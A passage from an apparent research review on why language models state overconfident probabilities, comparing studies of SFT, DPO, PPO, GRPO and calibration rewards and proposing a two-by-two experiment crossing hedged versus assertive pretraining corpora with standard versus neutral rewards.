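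Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. With reasoning, the base version of Qwen3 8B had a calibration error of 0.203 on those problems and the tuned version had 0.126, so the tuned model looked better calibrated. A study that lets only the tuned model reason would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of training.

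### Zhu and colleagues: damage from instruction tuning

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about SFT in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained Meta's original LLaMA 7B base model for three epochs on either Alpaca, whose examples were generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers. They recorded the models' token probabilities on three tasks: predicting a random next token, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions with five examples in the prompt.

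Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, and longer training worsened it further. Training on Alpaca worsened it the most. On MMLU, however, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, though its expected calibration error rose in later epochs. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, greatly reduced the loss of calibration.

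Zhu and colleagues then applied PPO to the Alpaca-tuned model and found no significant further harm to calibration. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. They trained with LoRA, which their earlier results had shown to limit the damage, and they started from a model whose calibration SFT had already worsened. The preference data came from GPT-4's rankings of model answers, not from people, so the experiment didn't test whether human raters' preference for confident answers causes overconfidence.

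### SuperHF: preference training with a supervised loss

Mukobi and colleagues also started from LLaMA 7B, but SFT on 12,379 instructions from the Dolly dataset improved its calibration. They then applied either PPO or their own method, SuperHF. In SuperHF, the model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model selects the best one, and the model trains on it with next-token loss plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

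Calibration on MMLU was tested by rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to one and sorting all four into ten bins. The score is the mean squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy.

| Starting model | Before preference training | After PPO | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA 7B after SFT | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

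The square roots of these scores give the typical distance from the diagonal, which fell from 14.6 to 9.0 percentage points with SFT, then rose to 10.1 with PPO or fell to 7.1 with SuperHF. PPO therefore worsened calibration only slightly. When PPO started from the base model, the score improved, but that run didn't significantly increase the reward, so it's a poor test of what successful RLHF does.

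SuperHF also earned a higher reward than PPO when both started from the same supervised model, so training towards answers that a reward model scores highly doesn't have to harm calibration. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that the supervised loss explains the improvement in calibration. However, they tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions, which were unlike the chat prompts used in training.

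### Three training methods applied to Qwen3 4B

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same question relative to one another. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, for 1,600 steps with each method. They measured confidence on classification tasks as the rescaled probability of the chosen label, and on mathematics and trivia as P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the options. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

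| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues found that ECE fell with all three training methods, while AUROC fell only with DPO. They still conclude that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, and they attribute the lower ECE after these two methods to higher accuracy. That explanation is plausible because the declines in ECE were small.

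In their detailed results for TriviaQA without supporting passages, the starting model's average confidence was about 18 points above its accuracy, and after GRPO it was about 5 points below. ECE fell only from 0.255 to 0.191, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. On the half of the questions where the GRPO model was least confident, its average confidence was near zero, but its answers were right 24% of the time. GRPO had rewarded it for correct yes-or-no verdicts on its own answers, and a model maximizes that reward by always giving the likelier verdict. The resulting probabilities were too extreme at both ends, so "overconfidence" is the wrong word for them.

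The SFT result is also a special case because the training data came from the same seven tasks as the test and included correct and incorrect answers labelled as such. The model was therefore trained on the same judgement that the researchers later used to measure its confidence. The ECE of 0.034 shows that next-token loss can restore calibration when the training examples match the test, but in ordinary instruction tuning they rarely match this closely.

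### Can the set-ups explain the conflict over SFT?

The table shows how the four studies differ on SFT.

| Study | Starting checkpoint | SFT data | Readout | Prompt | Calibration after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.1 base | Chat examples distilled from other models | Agreement among 50 samples | Five examples, with a chat template for tuned models | Better than after DPO |
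| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B base | Alpaca or OpenAssistant | Token probability | Task instruction, with five examples for MMLU | Usually worse than base |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B base | Dolly | Probabilities of all four letters | Multiple-choice question | Better than base |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3 4B Instruct | Examples from the tested tasks | Label probability, or "Yes" against "No" | No examples | Much better than the starting model |

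Differences in readout can't fully explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues and Mukobi and colleagues both read letter probabilities on MMLU from models built on LLaMA 7B, yet they found opposite effects. They did use different calibration metrics. Mukobi and colleagues don't mention weighting bins by size, as ECE does, so a few answers in a sparse bin could have had a large effect on their result.

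The amount of training is a more plausible explanation. The OpenAssistant model's calibration on MMLU improved in the first epoch and deteriorated afterwards, so researchers who stopped at different points could have reported opposite effects from the same run. This also fits the theory, because several passes over a small dataset can keep lowering the training loss after the held-out loss has begun to rise, and there is then no longer any reason to expect calibration.

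The training data probably matter too. Zhu and colleagues attribute Alpaca's greater harm to calibration to the similarity of its examples, which a language model generated from 175 seed tasks. Synthetic data alone is probably not the cause, because Zephyr's examples also came from other models. In the Qwen3 study, the close match between training and test data explains much of the improvement. The starting model also had more room to improve than a well-calibrated base model would have.

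The four results are therefore compatible if SFT helps calibration while the loss on test-like questions is falling and harms it once that loss rises. None of the four studies tested this directly. Researchers could test it by saving checkpoints throughout SFT and measuring ECE and the loss on correct answers to held-out questions at each one. If ECE and the loss don't rise together, overfitting doesn't explain the results.

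### When "base" does not mean pretrained only

The word "base" can also be misleading, as it is in the Qwen3 study. In their appendix, Xie and colleagues call Qwen3-4B-Instruct "the base model", meaning the model they started with, and describe the DPO reference copy as a pretrained checkpoint. A reader who took its ECE of 0.163 as the result of pretraining would conclude that pretraining leaves models badly calibrated and that every kind of post-training helps. The exact checkpoint name is a more reliable guide to how a model was trained than the label in a results table.

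*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward for calibrated confidence, and its main experiments start from a released base model, Qwen2.5 7B. It also includes a version trained with ordinary RLVR and no SFT stage, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning easier to see. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37. The lower ECE is misleading because the trained model's confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.50). Its ECE and Brier score both equalled its error rate, as they would if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

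The base model had a high ECE, and its stated confidence was already far too high before any post-training. This is only tentative support for the pretraining account, because a released base model may have learned from more than ordinary text. Developers can add instructions, solved questions or chat transcripts to the pretraining data, and text collected from the web in recent years contains many answers written by chat assistants.

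The high parse rates of Qwen's base models in Kim and Kang's test are indirect evidence of this. The chat template they were given may have helped, but it probably wouldn't have helped so much if they had never seen such a format. Nakkiran and colleagues list the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3 base models as "pretrained-only", but that label describes the training stage and doesn't rule out instructions in the pretraining text.

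Assistant transcripts in the pretraining data would make a base model behave more like an assistant, so the measured effect of SFT would be too small. They would also make it harder to tell whether overconfidence comes from pretraining text or from post-training. If a base model learned to write "95%" from these transcripts, the habit came from pretraining text, but another model's post-training may have produced that text.

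Researchers can search public training data for instructions and confidence statements, which is one reason to prefer families such as OLMo and Pythia. An earlier pretraining checkpoint can also help if the developer added instruction data late. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model size. However, earlier checkpoints have learned less, which can also affect their calibration. Zhu and colleagues found that Pythia's letter probabilities on MMLU generally became better calibrated during pretraining even though accuracy barely improved, and that ECE rose again at the final checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Testing several late checkpoints is therefore safer than relying on one.

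### Why released checkpoints cannot isolate one objective

Even a verified series of true base, SFT and DPO checkpoints can't show that the DPO loss caused a change in calibration. Between the SFT and DPO models, the developer usually changes the prompts, answers, learning rate and number of updates as well as the loss, so worse calibration after DPO could come partly from the new data or from further training of any kind. Developers also tend to publish one run per stage and may choose it for its benchmark scores, so the series doesn't show how much calibration varies between runs.

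The effect of a training stage also depends on what came before it. In Mukobi and colleagues' experiment, PPO reduced the calibration score by 0.0050 when it started from the base model and increased it by 0.0021 when it started from the supervised model. The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints therefore measures a stage's effect only at that point in the series.

Xie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the training objective, because they used the same starting model, questions and number of steps for all three training methods. But DPO used half the learning rate of SFT, and its rejected answers to the mathematics and trivia questions were empty strings. Those pairs could teach the model to give an answer rather than none, but not to prefer right answers to wrong ones. GRPO also trained the model on new answers it generated itself, which SFT and DPO did not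 use.

Researchers with a released SFT checkpoint can add a control by training it further with next-token loss on only the preferred answers from the DPO data, for as many updates as the DPO model received. If the DPO model is still much more overconfident than this control, neither the preferred answers nor the extra training can explain the difference. The rejected answers and the DPO loss remain possible causes, and separating their effects requires further training runs.

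## Experiments that can separate pretraining text from preference tuning

Even a complete series of checkpoints can't test the pretraining account directly, because every model in it learned from the same pretraining text. Let $O(C, R)$ be the overconfidence of a model pretrained on corpus $C$ and post-trained by procedure $R$, with $R = 0$ for no post-training. Comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version measures

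$$O(C, R) - O(C, 0)$$

This is the effect of post-training on that base model. The effect of the pretraining text is

$$O(C', R) - O(C, R)$$

where $C'$ is a different corpus. Researchers can't derive the second difference from the first, because no model in the series learned from $C'$.

Suppose a base model is 2 points overconfident and its chat-tuned version is 17 points overconfident. If the developer had pretrained on more cautious text, the chat-tuned version might still have been 17 points overconfident, or only 5. Both outcomes are compatible with the original measurements, so we can't tell from those measurements how much the pretraining text affects the chat-tuned model's overconfidence.

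### When an overconfident base model is evidence

If a base model is already overconfident, preference tuning can't be the only cause. But researchers first have to check that the model can state a probability at all, and rule out format failures, such as the model copying a number from the instructions instead of giving its own estimate.

The base model that Damani and colleagues tested stated far too much confidence on HotpotQA, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.54, and its Brier score was 0.53, compared with 0.24 for a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. The pretraining account can explain these figures, since a model that copies the high numbers people write would give them for right and wrong answers alike. But a model that failed to interpret the request and filled in a common number could produce the same figures.

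Two extra questions would help tell these cases apart. The first is about a probability that the prompt already determines, such as the chance of drawing a red marble from a bag of ten in which three are red. The second is about the probability that the model's answer is wrong. A model that reported 90% confidence in its answer should now report about 10%. If it reports 90% both times, it has learned which numbers usually follow such a request but isn't assessing its answer.

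If a base model passes both checks and is still overconfident, that supports the pretraining account. Researchers need one of the designs below to find out whether the text is responsible and how much it contributes after tuning. The designs are listed from the least to the most direct test of the effect of pretraining text.

| Design | What the researchers change | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
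| Tracing | Nothing | Which training examples may have influenced the stated confidence |
| Changing the reward | The reward in post-training | The effect of the reward on one pretrained model |
| Crossing models and tuning data | Both the pretrained model and the tuning data | Whether behaviour follows the pretrained model or the tuning data |
| Changing the corpus | The pretraining text | The effect of the text itself |

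### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

Xia and colleagues traced the stated confidence of three OLMo models and one Llama model. For each test question, they searched the training data by keyword for ten examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply.

They then estimated each example's influence from gradients, which give the direction in which a training step would change the model. They calculated one gradient for the training example and another for the test text, which consisted of the question, answer, request and stated number. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example should also make the test text more likely.

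Comparing every example in one set with every example in the other gives 100 comparisons per question. The table shows the ratio of wins for the question-and-answer examples to wins for the confidence examples.

| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

These differences are modest. A ratio of 0.78 means the question-and-answer examples won 44% of the comparisons, and a ratio of 1.42 means they won 59%. Each model's ratios for pretraining and post-training data fall on the same side of 1, so they don't identify one stage as the source of the habit. For Llama, only the post-training data were public, so the researchers couldn't compare the stages.

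Xia and colleagues also tested checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The later stages raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but generally didn't move it across 1. The researchers suggest that pretraining may determine which side of 1 a model falls on. SFT could explain this equally well, because every checkpoint they compared had been through it.

The method may not isolate the stated number either. When the researchers removed the number from the test text, the combined ratios fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the scores mostly reflect the question, answer and request. A more specific test would look for examples that make "0.9" more likely than "0.5" after the same answer.

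The conclusion also depends on how one summarises the scores. For OLMo-7B, the most influential example was usually pretraining text about confidence, although the ratio favours the question-and-answer examples. For OLMo2-13B, the question-and-answer examples had higher average influence but scored lower in most individual comparisons.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that keyword search misses relevant text with different wording, and that influence estimates for single examples can poorly predict the effect of retraining. They also searched one corpus, Dolma 1.7, for all the OLMo models. If a model's pretraining data differed, some of the examples may be text it was not trained on. A high influence score also doesn't show that an example made the stated confidence too high.

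Retraining is a more direct test. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do it without starting from scratch. Researchers choose test questions, find matching documents in one stretch of the pretraining data, edit them, and rerun training on that stretch from a saved checkpoint. In case studies of factual knowledge and gender bias, existing methods of finding the relevant documents only partly explained the models' behaviour. To test confidence this way, researchers could lower the confidence expressed in the documents that tracing identifies, retrain, and see whether the model's stated confidence falls. They would need the original data order and the optimizer's saved state as well as the model's weights.

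### Changing the reward

The preference-tuning account is easier to test, because researchers can train the same starting model with different rewards. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* first tested the reward models. It added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of each response and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the original dataset had marked the response as worse.

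This bias could come from pretraining. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been through pretraining and SFT, and the researchers note that preference datasets rarely include confidence scores. The reward model may therefore have learned from ordinary text to favour high numbers, and preference tuning may have passed this bias on to the chat-tuned model.

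The researchers next used PPO to train three models from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. The first was trained on ordinary prompts. The other two were trained on a set in which some prompts also asked the model to state its confidence, and they differed only in the reward model. One kept the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version further trained to reward high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets, when the models answered without reasoning first.

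| Training | GSM8K | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.861 (12.2%) | 0.093 (87.3%) | 0.208 (71.8%) |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.884 (11.0%) | 0.068 (91.1%) | 0.173 (76.4%) |
| PPO, confidence requests, ordinary reward model | 0.895 (10.5%) | 0.096 (90.4%) | 0.222 (77.5%) |
| PPO, confidence requests, calibrated reward model | 0.839 (11.9%) | 0.027 (89.8%) | 0.121 (77.1%) |

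The last two rows isolate the effect of the reward model. Replacing the ordinary reward model lowered ECE by about 6 to 10 points and changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. With the ordinary reward model, ECE was almost equal to the error rate on all three datasets, as it would be if the model had stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. A reward model that favours high confidence scores can therefore push stated confidence close to its maximum when training includes requests for confidence.

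Preference training usually includes few such requests, so the second row is closer to normal practice. In that row, ECE rose on GSM8K but fell on the other two datasets because accuracy improved. If the models were overconfident throughout, PPO raised average stated confidence by only about one point on each dataset. The supervised model was already stating about 97% on SciQ and 93% on CommonsenseQA. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before PPO, contrary to the simplest account, in which preference tuning causes it. The study didn't test the base model, so the overconfidence could have come from pretraining or from SFT.

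The same researchers propose a second method that leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence $s$ before scoring the response, then adjusts the score $\hat{r}$ according to how it compares with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent scores:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

They set $w$ to 2. If the average is 1.0, a response that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.1 when it is 0.1. A response that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at the higher confidence and 0.9 at the lower. This method reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.046.

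The researchers didn't report results for $w = 0$, a setting that would separate the two accounts better than a calibrated reward. The reward would then ignore the model's stated confidence, removing the incentive for high confidence without adding one for calibration. A calibrated reward teaches the model a new skill, so its success can't show that the ordinary reward caused the original problem.

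### Rewards based on correctness

Damani and colleagues compared two rewards that don't depend on human preferences at all. Starting from base Qwen2.5 7B, they trained one model with ordinary RLVR, where the reward $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For the other, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), they subtracted a Brier penalty based on the stated confidence $q$, so the reward is

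$$y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. With RLCR, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. With ordinary RLVR, it is 0.60 whatever confidence the model states. Under RLCR, an honest confidence of $p$ gives an average reward of $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model isn't encouraged to choose an answer it knows is wrong and give it zero confidence.

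The two rewards produced similar accuracy but very different calibration. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for RLVR. On six other datasets, average ECE was 0.21 for RLCR and 0.46 for RLVR.

RLCR also taught the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues checked this by testing both models on HotpotQA with and without that reasoning.

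| Training reward | ECE without uncertainty reasoning | ECE with uncertainty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Correctness and calibration (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came from training with the new reward, which lowered ECE by 0.28 without the reasoning and 0.31 with it. Adding the reasoning lowered ECE by only 0.03 to 0.06.

The RLVR model is a problem for the preference-tuning account. Its training involved no human raters, no prompts for a confidence and no reward for stating one. Yet its average stated confidence appears to have risen from about 93% to nearly 100%, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. A reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence can evidently still change it, perhaps because the model learns to write as though its answer were settled. An experiment with a neutral reward therefore also needs a supervised-only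 model, to show how much stated confidence changes without any reward.

### What raters penalise

Human raters could also affect a model's confidence through its wording, even if they never see a numerical estimate. Zhou and colleagues compared OpenAI's davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as examples of base, supervised and RLHF models. The base and supervised models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. They found the same shift between Llama 2 base models and their chat versions, but the chat versions had been through both SFT and RLHF, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

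An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The preference data used to train it were much less one-sided. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. Raters therefore seem to have favoured plain statements over both.

Preference tuning could still make a model sound overconfident by removing hedges such as "I think" from doubtful answers, even if those answers contain no expressions of certainty. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, nearly as often as on answers that expressed certainty, so users may trust a doubtful answer more once the hedge is gone.

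Hedged answers in the preference data may also have been worse answers, so the data can't show whether raters disliked the hedging itself. A cleaner experiment would show raters the same answer with and without a hedge, using both right and wrong answers. Training on their choices could teach a model good calibration if they prefer the unhedged version only when the answer is right, but it would discourage hedging even where it is justified if they prefer that version regardless.

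Base models prefer expressions of doubt, which is some evidence against a simple pretraining explanation, at least for wording. But Zhou and colleagues gave base and chat-tuned models the same instructions, without solved examples, so some of the difference could reflect how well the models followed instructions.

### Crossing pretrained models with tuning data

None of these reward experiments varies the pretrained model independently of post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did so for cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 tuned models.

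The researchers measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its responses with and without the misleading element. They grouped the models in two ways, by pretrained model and by tuning dataset, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group.

| Grouping | Silhouette score |
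|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 |
| At random | 0.014 |

Pretraining mattered more than the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. But 0.104 is low in absolute terms, so the groups overlapped considerably.

The result also doesn't mean that the biases were fully formed before tuning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, OLMo went from 0.04 before tuning to −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. The base models scored nearly the same, and tuning moved them in opposite directions. Developers had used different instruction data for the two tuned versions, but most of the cross-tuned models still moved in the same direction as the original tuned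 version of their pretrained model. This looks like an interaction, in which the effect of tuning depends on the pretrained model, and it can't be seen by comparing only the base models.

The experiment can't settle the cause of overconfidence. Itzhak and colleagues mention calibration only as a subject for future work. The certainty effect, one of the biases they study, concerns choices between sure and risky gains, not confidence in answers. Both instruction datasets involve supervised training, so the experiment includes no preference tuning. The controlled runs also used LoRA, which may limit how far tuning can change a model. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so any of these differences could explain why the tuned models resemble the pretrained models they came from.

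Researchers could still easily adapt the design by applying two preference datasets to each of two pretrained models and measuring signed overconfidence in all four combinations. They could then attribute differences to the pretrained model or the preference data, but not yet to the pretraining text specifically.

### Changing the pretraining text

To isolate the effect of pretraining text, researchers have to change only the corpus and keep the architecture, size and training procedure fixed. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of models for this purpose. It includes 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, 25 corpora and three random seeds. It evaluates accuracy and answer probabilities on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, so other researchers could measure token calibration on the released models without new pretraining.

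The useful corpora include a version of Dolma without Reddit and another without Flan, the instruction data that Itzhak and colleagues used. Comparing models trained on Dolma with and without Flan would show whether instructions in the pretraining data alter a base model's calibration, a possibility that complicates comparisons with released base models. The repeated runs would help separate such effects from chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even for the largest models.

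However, none of the 25 corpora was designed to vary hedging. Researchers could count hedges in each corpus and see whether models trained on more cautious text are better calibrated, but the corpora also differ in topic, quality and duplication. Models of 1 billion parameters or fewer may also be too weak to state meaningful probabilities. The collection is therefore better suited to testing token confidence than stated confidence, which is what the pretraining account is mainly about.

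*It's All Training* (2026) comes closer to the experiment we need. The researchers, led by the company PleIAs, pretrained small models entirely on synthetic text based mostly on Wikipedia, with no separate post-training. In 20% of the examples about facts, the response is a refusal, a correction of the question or a hedge instead of a confident answer. The reasoning passages also contain symbols for certainty and doubt.

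The models learned to use these symbols with some accuracy. The largest model's factual score averaged 0.50 when its reasoning used mostly symbols for certainty and 0.41 when it used mostly symbols for doubt. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, averaged 0.17 in both cases. The largest model also declined to describe 67% of subjects missing from its training articles, compared with 20% of those included. Pretraining text can therefore teach a model to express doubt without preference tuning.

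But the study can't show how much the hedging contributed, because its main comparison models learned from different text and also differed in format, factual content or post-training. In one test, the researchers removed the reasoning passages, including their symbols of doubt, but left the hedged answers in place. This lowered the TruthfulQA score by 9.1 points.

A search found no studies that vary only the hedging in pretraining text and then measure calibration. The closest experiments vary other content. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) changes only the final stretch of pretraining and then applies the same post-training, but it measures how well the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

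*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) shows a useful way to set up the control condition. It continued training base Qwen3-14B on about 13.6 million tokens of synthetic documents about animal welfare and the same amount of educational web text. The control model received twice as much web text and no synthetic documents, so both models had the same amount of extra training. The paper also did its own instruction tuning because it couldn't reproduce the developer's. A study of hedging could use the same approach at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining from scratch.

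### A two-by-two example

The missing experiment would pair each of two pretraining corpora with each of two rewards. One corpus contains hedged versions of doubtful claims, and the other contains assertive versions of the same claims. The standard reward is a reward model's score for a response with any expressions of confidence left in, and the neutral reward is the same model's score after a program has removed those expressions. The table gives two possible outcomes, in points of overconfidence.

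| Corpus | Reward | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Neutral | 3 | 3 |
| Assertive | Neutral | 7 | 5 |
| Hedged | Standard | 15 | 8 |
| Assertive | Standard | 19 | 22 |

In outcome 1, the assertive corpus adds 4 points with either reward, and the standard reward adds 12 points with either corpus. Both accounts are therefore partly right, but the reward has three times the effect of the corpus.

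In outcome 2, the assertive corpus adds 2 points with the neutral reward but 14 with the standard one. The standard reward adds 5 points with the hedged corpus but 17 with the assertive one. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

$$(22 - 8) - (5 - 3) = 12$$

Of the 19 points between the first and last rows, the corpus alone accounts for 2 and the reward alone for 5. Neither explains the other 12 by itself, because they appear only when a standard reward is used to tune a model that has learned assertive language.

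Ordinary pretraining text is probably closer to the assertive corpus, so researchers studying released models would observe only the second and fourth rows. In outcome 2, they would attribute all 17 points to the reward, even though changing the corpus would remove 14 of the 22 points of overconfidence in the final model.

### A protocol for the full experiment

A study could carry out this design as follows.

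1. **Build the two corpora from the same documents.** Use one model to rewrite every document twice, so that its style affects both versions. Keep the facts, topics and number of tokens the same, and vary only the expressed confidence, including percentages. The hedged version should express more doubt about claims that are more often wrong. Hedging everything equally would teach underconfidence instead of calibration. Remove chat transcripts and instructions from both versions.
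2. **Repeat the pretraining.** Train at least five models on each corpus with different seeds, either from scratch or from a shared early checkpoint. Tuning one pretrained model many times can't replace these runs, because it doesn't show how much pretraining itself varies.
3. **Apply the same SFT to every model.** The examples should contain no statements of confidence. Save this checkpoint as the supervised-only condition.
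4. **Tune each model with both rewards.** Use the same prompts, including some that ask for a confidence, and the same number of updates. Build one reward model and use it throughout, since a reward model built from each pretrained model could carry the effect of the corpus into the reward.
5. **Measure every checkpoint in the same way.** Read the probabilities of the answer letters and ask for a stated percentage, with a plain few-shot prompt and with the chat template. Report signed overconfidence, accuracy, AUROC, Brier score and parse rate.
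6. **Check that both changes worked.** The base models from the two corpora should differ in how much they hedge when continuing ordinary text, and both rewards should improve the responses by the reward model's own scores.

Five runs per corpus would be enough to detect a large interaction but not a small corpus effect. Suppose the average overconfidence of models trained on the same corpus has a standard deviation of 3 points between pretraining runs. With five runs per corpus, the 95% interval for the corpus effect extends about 4.4 points either way, so a 4-point effect could not be distinguished from zero. Ten runs would narrow the margin to 2.8 points. If the effect of the reward has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the margin for the interaction with five runs is about 5.8 points, which is small enough to detect a 12-point interaction.

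The researchers should decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter. With a threshold of 3 points, for example, they could interpret the stated-confidence results as follows.

| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The corpus effect is within 3 points of zero with both rewards, although the base models hedge differently | The pretraining account |
| The standard reward adds less than 3 points to the neutral reward with both corpora, although both rewards improved the responses | The preference-tuning account |
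| Both effects are large and the interaction is small | Any claim that one account is the whole explanation |
| The interaction is large | Any attempt to give each cause a fixed share of the overconfidence |
| Both effects are small, but all the tuned models are overconfident | Both accounts, in favour of SFT or another shared part of the training |

The first two results each require the whole 95% interval to fall within the threshold, because a wide interval around zero would show only that the study was too small. The researchers should analyse letter probabilities separately, since the reward could change them while the corpus changes only the stated percentages.

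A small corpus effect is weaker evidence against the pretraining account if the study continues training an existing base model instead of starting from scratch. The existing model has already been trained on a huge amount of assertive text, and a few million hedged tokens may not be enough to change what it learned. Repeating the experiment with several amounts of rewritten text would show whether the effect is still growing as the amount increases.
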